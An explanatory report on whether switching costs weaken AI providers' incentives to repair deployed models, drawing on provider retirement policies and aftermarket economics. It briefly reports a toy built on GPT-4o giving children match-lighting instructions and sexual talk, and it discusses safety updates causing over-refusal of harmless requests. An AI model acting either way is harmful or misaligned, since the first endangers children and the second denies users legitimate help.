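# Customer lock-in and safety fixes after release: do switching costs weaken AI providers' incentive to repair deployed models?

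## Background: the customers, the costs of leaving and the question

Companies that develop large AI models, called *providers* here, sell access to them. Many of the buyers are other companies, called *deployers*, which build the models' answers into a product or an internal system. A deployer's software usually sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers or on those of a cloud company. A deployer that has built on one provider's model for some time may find it expensive to move to another. Providers sometimes learn only after release that a model behaves harmfully. If their customers cannot easily leave, do providers have less reason to repair it?

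Economists had a similar worry about *aftermarkets* long before AI. These are the markets for what a customer needs after the first purchase, such as parts, repairs, support or updates. The best-known dispute was over Kodak's dealings with photocopier owners who needed parts and service. For AI models, the equivalent of a repair is a *safety fix*, which is any change a provider makes after release to reduce a model's harmful behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether lock-in reduces safety fixes by AI providers, so the evidence is indirect.

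The talking teddy bear Kumma is a simple example of a product built on a hosted model. The Singapore-based toymaker FoloToy was the deployer, OpenAI was the provider, and children were the end users, the people who use a deployer's product and often have no dealings with the provider. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear explained how to find and light matches and, when researchers prompted it, talked at length about sex. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). The OECD's incident record, *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), names the model as GPT-4o and adds that FoloToy stopped selling the bear and began a safety review. AFP reported, citing FoloToy's website, that Kumma later ran on a chatbot from Coze,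 a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

The bear changed provider after OpenAI had cut FoloToy off, so FoloToy did not choose to leave an unsafe model. None of the reported steps changed GPT-4o itself.

### Installed base, switching cost and lock-in

A provider's *installed base* is all the customers using its product at a given time, whether or not they could easily leave. *Switching cost* is everything a deployer must spend or lose to move to another provider, including engineering, testing, retraining and disruption. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) count repair among the sources of switching cost. A buyer faces this kind of switching cost if they will need service later and would find it costly to get it from anyone but the original supplier. Deployers of closed models are in a similar position because they can add their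 own filters, but only the provider can retrain the model.

A customer is *locked in* when its switching cost exceeds what it would gain by leaving. Either amount can change, which is one reason to accept Farrell and Klemperer's remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute". A deployer that tolerates an occasional rude answer, for example, may well leave over a failure that brings lawsuits.

The size of a provider's installed base is separate from how locked in those customers are. One provider may have thousands of deployers that could move their requests elsewhere with little work, while another has twenty whose products depend on specially trained versions of its model. Size and lock-in also have opposite effects on the incentive to fix failures. A larger base can raise the return on a fix, because the provider can often make it once and give it to everyone. Lock-in lowers the return, because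 customers who cannot leave keep paying either way. This second effect depends on the *exit threat*, the revenue a provider expects to lose from customers leaving if it does not fix a failure. A failure puts at risk only the business of *contested customers*, meaning new customers and existing ones who could still choose another provider.

### The claim as a chain

The argument that lock-in weakens repair has four links:

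1. As a deployer integrates a provider's model into its product, its switching cost rises.
2. As switching costs rise, fewer customers would leave over an unfixed failure, and the exit threat shrinks.
3. With a smaller exit threat, an unfixed failure costs the provider less.
4. The provider therefore makes fewer safety fixes, or makes them more slowly.

Evidence on how integration relates to switching costs comes from provider documentation, surveys and accounts of migrations. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a business would have to redo: coding agents configured and built into its software pipeline, connections to outside tools with their credentials and access rules, prompt libraries, and test suites tuned to one model's behaviour. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add the retraining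 of staff and the extra services that providers bundle with their models. A deployer's team also gradually learns where a model fails and how best to adapt it, and this knowledge may not carry over to a rival's model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, call this "learning-based lock-in". In their formal model, the provider can influence the process by charging a low fee early on to encourage use, or by withholding information that would also make a rival's model easier to adopt. They hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so their results cover how dependence builds up but not repair.

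The size of these costs is less clear. In a survey of 500 US executives by Zapier, a company that sells tools for switching between models, nearly three-quarters said that losing their AI vendor would at least disrupt daily operations. By contrast, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) judges dependence on AI infrastructure to be generally less binding than dependence on business software, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the customer's code remains portable. Both can be true of different deployers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that routing gateways and common interfaces may lower switching costs over time, but still expects a company to depend on a single provider if it has designed its product around one model's features or a specially trained version of that model. Cursor, a coding tool, is less tied to one provider, as Xu and colleagues describe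 it as combining models from several developers.

Spending records and observed departures are better evidence than contracts alone of whether switching costs reduce the threat of customers leaving. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports from the company's stock-market filing that its customers can leave at any time, while it has committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of computing power. A customer that is legally free to leave may still face a year of engineering work, and a provider with large fixed bills has reason to fear even a few departures. Anthropic's five biggest customers brought in about a quarter of its revenue between January and September 2026, though none brought in more than 10 per cent, according to McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Any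 one of the five could probably get Anthropic's attention in a way that a small deployer could not.

Much of the discussion of customers leaving concerns price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". This is some evidence that industry figures take departures seriously, but it does not show whether customers would leave over a safety failure. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* also describes switching costs as surmountable, particularly when the gap in price and performance is wide enough.

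Whether a weaker exit threat makes failures less costly for a provider is mostly a question of theory and law. Besides losing existing customers, a provider that leaves a failure unfixed may face lawsuits, action by regulators, bad publicity and the loss of future customers. If those other costs are large, the exit threat could vanish without much effect on repair. Economic theory and formal models help show when it would matter. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) comes closest to formalizing the whole chain from lock-in to weaker repair, but by a different route. In its model, a locked-in deployer has little use for evidence of harm because it cannot credibly threaten to leave or demand compensation. It therefore monitors the AI model less, regulators get less evidence, and the provider, facing a lower risk of penalties, puts less effort into reducing harm.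 The provider's revenue from the deployer does not change, so lock-in might weaken repair even where no customer was likely to leave.

The nearest large body of evidence on the final step, to fewer or slower fixes, comes from ordinary software, where researchers can measure *patch time*, the time between a software maker learning of a flaw and releasing a fix. Case records of AI failures are closer to the subject, but they are few and seldom show why a provider acted. A proper test on AI providers would need a measure of lock-in. Burnat and Davidson suggest several, including the use of specially trained models, provider-specific tools, retraining costs and observed switching. They also warn against simple comparisons, because deeply integrated deployers may have riskier uses to begin with, and more unrepaired harm among them would then prove little about lock-in.

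### A worked example

Suppose a deployer pays a provider $1 million a year for a model with an unfixed failure that costs the deployer $150,000 a year in refunds, complaints and staff time. A rival offers an otherwise equally good model without the failure at the same price, so leaving would save the deployer $450,000 over the three years it considers, before switching costs. If switching costs $600,000, the deployer stays, and the provider loses nothing by leaving the failure alone. If switching costs $200,000, the deployer leaves, and the provider forgoes $3 million of revenue.

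In general, the deployer leaves when its yearly gain from leaving, multiplied by the number of years it looks ahead, exceeds its switching cost. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results:

| Case | Gain from leaving over three years | Switching cost | Deployer's choice | Provider's revenue at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly switching | $450,000 | $600,000 | Stays | None |
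| Cheap switching | $450,000 | $200,000 | Leaves | $3 million |
| Costly switching, and the failure costs $250,000 a year | $750,000 | $600,000 | Leaves | $3 million |
| Costly switching, and the rival is $100,000 a year cheaper | $750,000 | $600,000 | Leaves | $3 million |
| Cheap switching, but the rival's model has a similar failure costing $100,000 a year | $150,000 | $200,000 | Stays | None |

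With the more expensive failure, the deployer leaves despite the high switching cost. If the chain holds, lock-in should therefore weaken the pressure to repair moderate failures more than the pressure to repair severe ones. The cheaper rival would save the deployer only $300,000 over three years, which is too little to justify the move by itself. Combined with the failure, it is enough, so a fix would keep the customer. A deployer can credibly threaten to leave over safety only if it can afford to switch and the rival's model is safer. Low switching costs are therefore of little help when the rival's model has much the same failure.

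The example leaves out a good deal. The $3 million is revenue, and the provider would lose less than that in profit because it would no longer pay to run the model for the customer. Providers also don't usually know a deployer's switching cost. If a provider thought there was a one-in-four chance that the cost was $200,000 and a three-in-four chance that it was $600,000, its expected revenue loss in the basic case would be $750,000.

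The same figures help distinguish lock-in from the size of a customer base. The provider might have a hundred such deployers and a fix that costs $5 million. If all of them face the $600,000 switching cost, no revenue is at risk from departures, even though together they pay $100 million a year. If just two could leave for $200,000, the provider could lose $6 million, and the fix is worth making, at least on revenue alone. The other ninety-eight get the fix too, provided that everyone uses the same model, so a few customers who can leave can protect many who are locked in.

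### Harm to people outside the contract

The failure considered so far costs the deployer money. Many safety failures mainly hurt someone else, such as a child with a talking toy, a patient, or a person targeted by a fraudster using the model. The deployer takes such harm into account only if it leads to lost sales, legal claims or bad publicity. PIRG's report put that kind of pressure on FoloToy. If no outside group had tested the bear, the company might have had little reason to look for another model.

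Suppose the failure in the example costs the deployer nothing but does $2 million of harm a year to other people. The deployer would gain nothing by leaving, so the exit threat is zero even if switching is free. Now suppose the failure also costs the deployer $150,000 a year, as before, and switching is still free. The deployer leaves, and the provider's whole $3 million is at risk. But the exit threat cannot exceed what customers pay, so a fix that cost $4 million would still lose the provider money, although it would prevent more than $6 million of harm, mostly to outsiders, over the three years.

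The extreme case is a catastrophe. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that covering one might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole insurance industry. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to anyone other than investors. That emphasis is unsurprising in a document meant to inform investors, but a provider that weighed only its revenue would also overlook risks to others.

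Injured people may also struggle to make either company pay. Hopkins and colleagues describe how a deployer can blame the provider's model while the provider blames the way the deployer used it, leaving the injured person to go from one support desk to another. Providers can also write terms that disclaim responsibility, and a deployer with few alternatives can't easily refuse them. Lock-in may therefore do damage by helping to settle who bears the cost of a failure, even if it doesn't affect the exit threat.

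Burnat and Davidson reach a similar conclusion about harm to outsiders. In their equations, how closely a deployer monitors the model depends on how much of the harm the deployer bears. As that share approaches zero, so does monitoring, even if switching is free. The provider's effort then depends on what regulators and auditors can detect without the deployer's help.

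## Provider documents: how a safety fix reaches a deployer's product

Even a provider that wants to repair a model has to get the repair into its customers' products. Some fixes take effect on the provider's own computers and need no work from the deployer, but others don't reach a product until the deployer changes its software.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the steps a provider can take against a dangerous model after release into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can send requests, restrictions on capabilities or features, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) uses much the same list. O'Brien and colleagues wrote about catastrophic risks, where cutting off access quickly may matter more than a lasting repair. For ordinary failures, it is more useful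 to group these measures by how each one reaches a product, and to add standing instructions, which their list omits.

The last column of the table is about a *pinned version*, an unchanging release of a model that a deployer keeps using while newer releases come out.

| Fix | Who acts | How fast it works once ready | What the deployer must do | Does it reach a pinned version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
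| Changed standing instructions | Usually the deployer | From the next request | Edit and test the text | Yes |
| Input or output filter | Provider, deployer or both | At once | Nothing, unless the filter blocks legitimate work | Yes |
| Account or feature restriction | Provider | At once, or in stages | Replace whatever it has lost | Yes |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Provider or deployer | At once | Change the model's name in its software, if pinned | No |
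| Retrained release | Provider, then often the deployer | At the deployer's pace, if pinned | Test the new model and switch to it | No |
| Retirement of the flawed model | Provider or reseller | Usually after weeks or months of notice | Move to another model in time | Yes, by ending it |

### How each fix works

Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, tell the model how to behave and are sent with each user's request. The deployer normally writes them for its own product. OpenAI let customers store reusable prompts on its servers, but scheduled that feature to end on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own code. A provider can suggest safer wording, but relies on each deployer to copy it in.

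Filters check a model's inputs or outputs. O'Brien and colleagues give the examples of blocking code that looks like malware and the genetic sequences of viruses. They argue that such filters should act automatically, because the damage may be done by the time a person has read the answer. A filter runs outside the model, so the provider can add one without altering a pinned version. Deployers may notice only if the filter also blocks requests that their products need.

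A provider can also restrict a deployer's account without the deployer's cooperation, as OpenAI did when it suspended FoloToy. Restrictions can be selective. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a provider discovers that people are misusing automated agents built on its model, so it brings back an hourly request limit but exempts approved customers such as emergency services. A provider can also limit a risky capability to customers it has vetted. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list a more permissive version of Gemini 4 Argon for defensive cybersecurity, available only to customers on an approved list.

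Providers may withdraw a feature much more slowly when customers rely on it. OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out inactive ones. It will shut out the rest in January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure, but a provider could follow the same schedule to remove a dangerous feature gradually.

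Rollback sends requests back to an earlier model that lacks the flaw. The provider can do this alone if the deployer uses a moving name, which points to whichever release the provider currently chooses. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one, "chat-latest", whose underlying model OpenAI regularly updates. Google switched its "latest" names to new models in January 2026. Either company could point a name back to an older model if one without the flaw was still running. A deployer pinned to the flawed release would have to switch models itself.

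Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and is the fix that pinning most clearly blocks. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration of an existing model ID, the name that a deployer's software uses to request a model. It gives an updated version a new ID, and the deployer must switch to that ID to get the update. The same is true for deployers who buy through a cloud company, since Anthropic's *Choosing a model* describes versions with the same date as identical on every platform. Microsoft, which resells models from OpenAI and others, also fixes the weights once a model is generally available. It may still patch security holes in the software that runs the model, but it promises that these patches will not affect the model's outputs, so they cannot make a harmful answer less likely.

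So a provider can remove a flaw in the weights from every product only by retiring the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that requests to a retired model fail. If a deployer has not switched to another model by then, its product breaks.

### Notice periods and automatic upgrades

Resellers have their own retirement rules. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones.

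| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google's Gemini API | About four weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and two for Gemini 4 Argon | Google sends the requests to a successor |
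| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days, or 30 for previews | The deployer's software moves to a successor or stops working, depending on its settings |
| AWS Bedrock | Varies by model | For earlier models, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement |

OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire a model with less than the usual notice. OpenAI's notice periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement over security or compliance problems. Their notice periods therefore don't require either company to keep a seriously unsafe model in service. Anthropic's retirement page contains no such exception, although its contracts may.

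The notice providers actually give also varies more than their rules suggest. OpenAI gave six months for GPT-5 but three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* set a general minimum of six months; the minimum is now 60 days. Anthropic gave users of Claude 1 about nine weeks in 2024, users of Claude 2 six months in 2025, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 60 days in November 2026. Shorter notice removes the old model's flaws sooner but gives deployers less time to check the replacement for new ones.

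Google has gone furthest in moving customers to new models without any action on their part. Gemini 3.7 Flash became generally available on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, Google announced that requests naming that model now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer that had deliberately chosen a stable release was using a different model eight weeks later without changing its code. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, records the same change for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1 December, announced on 2 November. In September, Google had assured existing users that it would keep serving the 2.5 models until further notice. When a provider redirects requests this way, a safety improvement in a new model can reach even deployers that pay no attention, although Google did not present these changes as safety fixes.

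Under rules that Google Cloud published in spring 2026, by contrast, requests to a retired model typically return an error. Whether a fix reaches a product can therefore depend on which Google service the deployer uses.

Microsoft leaves more of the choice to the deployer. On its standard services, a deployer can upgrade whenever Microsoft names a new default version, upgrade only when Microsoft retires the current version, or never upgrade and let the product stop working. Microsoft does not automatically upgrade customers who reserve computing capacity in advance. When it retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved customers on its regional Standard service to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before the upgrade, so customers who wanted to test it first had to do so elsewhere.

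A reseller may also keep offering a model after its maker retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own service on 19 February 2026, but Bedrock customers had until 28 April, according to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. Some older Bedrock models enter a period of extended access at a price the provider sets, according to the technical blog Barking Iguana. In other cases, the reseller may retire a model first. A Microsoft schedule listed GPT-4.1 for retirement in October 2026, three months before OpenAI's own date.

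Fine-tuned models can last longer still. OpenAI shuts them down together with the base model, but Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running until October 2027. Deployers that use fine-tuned models are probably among the most locked in, and because these models can run longer, they may also be among the last to stop using original weights that contain a flaw.

### Why a deployer may not want the fix

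A deployer's software can depend on details of a model's behaviour that have nothing to do with safety. For example, an insurer's system might expect every claim summary to contain the same six fields in the same order. The technology site news.baeke.info (2026) describes how a replacement model can drop fields, change the format of its answers, write longer and more hedged summaries, or use software tools in a different order. These changes don't cause crashes or raise the error rate, so users may notice them before the deployer does.

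Safety training can also cause *over-refusal*, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble dangerous ones. A pharmacist's reference tool that stopped answering questions about overdoses would be less useful and arguably less safe. The documents described here give no figures for how often safety updates cause over-refusal. The account of missing fields and altered formats also lacks measurements, and it describes upgrades in general rather than safety fixes. Deployers have reason to be wary, but how often safety fixes break their products remains uncertain.

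A retrained model also rarely brings the safety fix alone, so a deployer that wants only the fix usually has to accept other changes. Customers whom Google moved off Gemini 2.5 Pro had to deal with changes to how the model calls other software, new controls over how long it reasons, and the loss of settings that adjust how varied its answers are. Anthropic has removed similar settings, so requests that include them now fail under its newest interface. In its notice about the move from Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, Google warned that the new model may reason longer on complex tasks, which can increase cost and delay.

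Deployers can protect themselves by pinning a model version. Varshney (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, told a customer that it could either follow the latest default version or stay on a chosen version until that version was retired. Microsoft advises companies to treat a new model like any other major software upgrade, with a named owner, a tested fallback and a plan for reversing the change. These precautions are sensible, but each adds time between the release of a fix and its use.

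The deployer in the earlier example, which loses $150,000 a year to an unfixed failure, might reasonably turn down a repair. Suppose the provider releases a corrected model, and adapting to any new release costs the deployer $100,000. The deployer already plans to move to the next major release in six months. Adopting the corrected model now would save it $75,000 in failure costs but require an extra $100,000 migration, so it waits. If the failure cost $250,000 a year, adopting the corrected model now would save $125,000, and the deployer would upgrade at once.

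This resistance changes the provider's incentives too. VentureBeat reported that developers objected in 2025 when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. O'Brien and colleagues expected such pressure to grow as customers came to depend on models, and thought that shareholders and possibly regulators might add to it. They contrasted this with Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of its science model Galactica after three days, both before many other products depended on them. Two cases cannot show how a provider would treat a model that thousands of companies use, but they make the concern plausible.

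The risk that customers will leave can also discourage a fix. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model may break customers' applications and drive those customers to competitors. A provider whose customers can leave easily has to consider that risk, while a provider with locked-in customers can make a disruptive change and expect most of them to stay. Lock-in may therefore weaken the pressure to start a repair while also making a disruptive repair less risky for the provider. Which effect is larger would depend on whether the failure or the fix angered customers more.

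This complicates measuring the effect of lock-in. Upgrading to a provider's next model and moving to a rival both involve rewriting prompts and repeating tests, so a deployer that finds one difficult will often find the other difficult too. Heavily integrated deployers might therefore run flawed models for longer even if the provider released a fix promptly. Researchers would need to separate the time the provider took to release a fix from the time each deployer took to adopt it.

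### Slow uptake of newer models

Many large companies keep using older models. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI. Among OpenAI's customers, 46 per cent had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version in live use. Among Anthropic's, 75 per cent were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5. Wang and colleagues say that companies often kept OpenAI's earlier models because they had adopted them early and the models continued to "work well enough".

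The gap between the two providers is less informative than it looks. GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5.1, which was released on 13 November 2025, so customers had had less than three months to adopt GPT-5.2 when the results appeared on 30 January 2026. They had had Sonnet 4.5 since late September. A company that had not adopted GPT-5.2 might have been using the recent GPT-5.1, and one that had adopted it might still have been running older models elsewhere. The survey company also did not choose respondents at random, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may over-represent companies further ahead with AI.

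The published results are good evidence that a new release does not quickly replace the old ones, and that a repair available only in the newest model would therefore miss many products at first. The results do not cover safety, and they do not establish that the older models were less safe, since OpenAI could have added filters around them and a newer model can introduce new failures. It is also unclear whether executives who found a model good enough knew of any harm it had caused. Customers can keep using an old model only until the provider retires it. OpenAI will shut down the original GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, and customers still using it will have to move whether or not they want the changes.

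## Aftermarket theory and how well it fits AI providers

Much of the economic argument about how sellers treat customers who have committed to a product grew out of the dispute over Kodak's photocopiers and micrographic equipment, which stores documents as tiny images on film. The theory is mainly about prices, so it needs some adjustment to apply to safety fixes.

### The Kodak case

In the early 1980s, independent repair companies began competing with Kodak to service its machines, sometimes at half Kodak's price. According to a US Department of Justice brief, Kodak adopted a policy in 1985 and 1986 of selling parts for its new micrographic machines only to owners who repaired the machines themselves or used Kodak's service. It also had a policy of not selling copier parts to the independents, and it got the outside firms that made some of its parts to agree to supply them only to Kodak.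 Many independents closed or lost business, and owners who had preferred them had to use Kodak. Kodak's stated aims included protecting its reputation for quality and holding fewer parts in stock.

Eighteen repair companies sued Kodak in 1987, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ISO Litigation Legacy of Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services* (2012). Kodak replied that it faced strong rivals in the market for new machines, such as Xerox and IBM. It argued that if it overcharged for repairs, buyers would choose another brand and it would lose more than it gained. It asked the courts to adopt the rule that a company without power over machine sales could never have power over repairs.

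The US Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Image Technical Services, Inc.* (1992). The decision let the case go to trial without settling whether Kodak had broken the law. Kodak controlled nearly all the parts and 80 to 95 per cent of the servicing, and there was no evidence that its machine sales had dropped after it raised service prices. A jury later awarded the repair companies $72 million.

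The Court thought that information costs and switching costs could explain why machine sales had held up. To compare brands, a buyer would need to know how often each machine would break down, what repairs would cost and how much work would be lost to downtime. Buyers couldn't know some of this at the time of purchase, because a manufacturer could change its prices later. An owner who had already paid for an expensive machine would put up with some increase in service prices before replacing it.

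Overcharging is therefore profitable if switching costs are high compared with the price increase and there are many locked-in customers compared with new ones. Suppose a seller has 900 locked-in customers and raises its yearly service charge by $100, which brings in $90,000. The increase also drives away 20 new buyers, each worth $3,000 in profit, so the seller loses $60,000 but still gains $30,000 overall. With only 300 locked-in customers, the increase would bring in $30,000, and the seller would lose $30,000 overall.

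### How far new buyers protect old ones

Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that a sensible buyer would count the expected cost of repairs before choosing a machine. He considered any harm to locked-in owners a "brief perturbation" and no concern of competition law. The economist Carl Shapiro reached a similar view in 1995, concluding that serious or lasting harm to consumers from monopolised aftermarkets was "likely to be rare", especially where the equipment market was competitive (quoted in Cabral, 2009, *Aftermarket Power and Basic Market Competition*). Reputation is central to this argument. According to *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* (2016), Shapiro and David Teece thought that manufacturers who cared about their reputations were unlikely to exploit existing customers.

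Other economists doubted that competition law was the right tool. Klein (1993), in *Market Power in Antitrust*, argued that sellers take advantage of committed buyers throughout the economy, and that contract law should deal with this because it does not involve monopoly power. Carlton and Waldman, in *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets*, showed that some restrictions on competition in aftermarkets can be efficient. Both arguments are consistent with locked-in customers getting a bad deal.

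Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz (1993), in *The Economics of Customer Lock-In and Market Power in Services*, gave the most direct answer to Shapiro's side. They found that competition for new buyers only partly protects existing customers. In their model of an imperfectly competitive equipment market, a seller that cares about its reputation charges less for service than a monopolist would, but always more than cost. Making the equipment market more competitive does not bring the service price down to cost. The result holds even when buyers are fully informed and foresee everything, so it does not depend on the ignorance that worried the Court. MacKie-Mason had testified for the plaintiffs in some of these lawsuits, but the argument rests on the model.

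A seller benefits from a high service price now, through customers it already has, while the lost sales come later. In *Exercising Market Power in Proprietary Aftermarkets* (Borenstein, Mackie-Mason and Netz, 2000), the seller weighs the two and sets a price above cost unless a long-term contract covers every eventuality. Small increases are particularly safe for the seller. The 1993 paper gives the example of a 5 per cent rise in service prices that adds only half a per cent to the lifetime cost of the equipment, which would lead few owners to replace a computer system.

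Many of the companies accused of exploiting customers were in financial trouble. Wang Laboratories was bankrupt, and Data General and Unisys had lost money for years. Borenstein and colleagues argued that this was possible because competition for new customers can use up all the profit a company makes from old ones. A provider's overall losses would therefore be poor evidence that it treats its locked-in customers well.

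### Invest, then harvest

In this pattern, a seller *invests* in customers by offering them good terms and later *harvests* them by offering worse ones. Two early models are Paul Klemperer's *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (1987) and Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro's *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988). Lawyers cited both in a 1991 brief in *Eastman Kodak Company v. Image Technical Services Inc*.

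Suppose a service costs $100 a year to supply and a customer would have to spend $30 to switch. In the second year, the seller can charge up to $130 before the customer leaves for a rival charging $100. Sellers know this in the first year, so they compete for the customer by cutting the price as far as $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, the same as if switching were free. Customers fare worse in Klemperer's model, because those who foresee the later increase may not respond much to the early discount, and sellers then have less reason to offer it. In Farrell and Shapiro's model, new customers keep arriving, but a seller that already has locked-in customers tends to charge them a high price and leave the newcomers to its rival, so the newcomers do little to protect existing customers.

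Cabral's model describes a case where the early discount fully compensates customers. Two sellers compete for one new customer at a time while old customers gradually leave. If the value of the aftermarket grows in proportion to the number of customers, sellers give up all their later profits through lower initial prices, and the new customer is equally well off whether or not the seller has power later. But Cabral assumes that this power only moves money from customers to sellers, whereas leaving a cheap repair undone destroys value. A low introductory price may compensate the deployer, but it doesn't compensate a child or patient whom the failure harms.

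Nor does it follow that a seller who can overcharge customers will also neglect repairs. Suppose the service in the example develops a failure that costs each customer $25 a year, and fixing it would cost the seller $10 per customer. The seller's profit in the second year depends on whether it can raise the price and whether the customer notices the failure:

| Situation in the second year | Profit per customer with the fix | Profit per customer without it |
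|---|---|---|
| The seller can raise the price, and customers notice the failure | $20 | $5 |
| The price stays at $100, and customers notice the failure | –$10 | $0 |
| The seller can raise the price, but customers do not notice the failure | $20 | $30 |

In the top row, a customer will pay only $105 if the failure remains, so the seller does better to repair it and charge $130. The seller uses the power it gets from lock-in to charge more. It skips the repair when it cannot raise the price or when customers don't know about the failure. If the harm falls on outsiders, the figures are the same as in the bottom row. Concern about AI providers therefore depends less on lock-in alone than on lock-in combined with fixed prices, hidden failures or harm to other people.

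A fast-growing seller is less tempted to exploit locked-in customers because it has more future business to lose. This protects existing customers only if new customers get the same terms or hear about the neglect. Concern for reputation similarly restrains sellers, but Borenstein and colleagues point out that a seller can profit from a good reputation for a while and then leave the market or change its strategy. Reputation should also protect safety less well than it protects prices, because a buyer can read a price list but may never hear about a failure that a provider chose not to fix.

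A long contract can stop a seller from raising its price later, but it is harder to write one that requires the right repairs, because neither side knows in advance how the model will fail. A contract that limits only the price could make matters worse, since it moves the seller from the top row of the table to the middle one. Deployers would do better to ask for a contract that requires the seller to investigate reported failures and respond by a deadline.

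### A model of AI providers and deployers

Xu and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to AI in their model of learning-based lock-in. A provider sells to one deployer in the first of two periods, and a rival arrives in the second. The provider chooses a high or low fee per use and its *openness*, meaning how much information and access it gives to help people adapt its model. Openness immediately makes the model easier for the deployer to adapt, but some of what the provider publishes will later make the rival's model easier to adapt too.

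The deployer decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into its product, and the amount of use equals that effort. Each use earns the deployer revenue *θ* and costs it the fee *w*. Adapting the model costs *cQ*²/(1 + *η*), where *c* sets the general level of costs and *η* is openness. The deployer's most profitable effort is therefore

*Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* – *w*) / 2*c*

A lower fee or greater openness leads to more use, which teaches the deployer how to work with that provider's models. In the second period, this experience makes staying cheaper by a factor of 1 + *kQ*, where *k* is the strength of learning. The provider's earlier openness makes leaving cheaper by a factor of 1 + *η*. If both providers then offer the same terms, the deployer stays when *kQ* is at least *η*, even without a contract or exit fee.

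The provider has three strategies. Under *Harvest*, it charges the high fee, is fully open and lets the deployer leave in the second period. Under *Defend*, it charges the high fee but holds back enough information to keep the deployer. Under *Dominate*, it charges the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the provider is fairly open.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, with revenue of 5 per use, a cost level of 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

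| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | **7.92** | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer isn't worth the lost revenue. As learning grows stronger, the provider first withholds information and then lowers its prices. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real provider.

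Under Harvest, the provider takes its profit early and then lets the customer go, which is nearly the opposite of harvesting in the older theory. A deployer that stays pays the low fee in the second period, even under Defend. But Xu and colleagues consider only levels of learning at which the provider could not keep the deployer at the high fee. A deployer with stronger lock-in might well face the higher price that Borenstein and colleagues predict.

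The paper is about fees and openness, not safety. Defend is probably the strategy most relevant to repair, because some information that helps a deployer move to a rival could also help it find failures and work around them. A provider that withheld technical documentation to keep a customer might unintentionally make its model harder to check.

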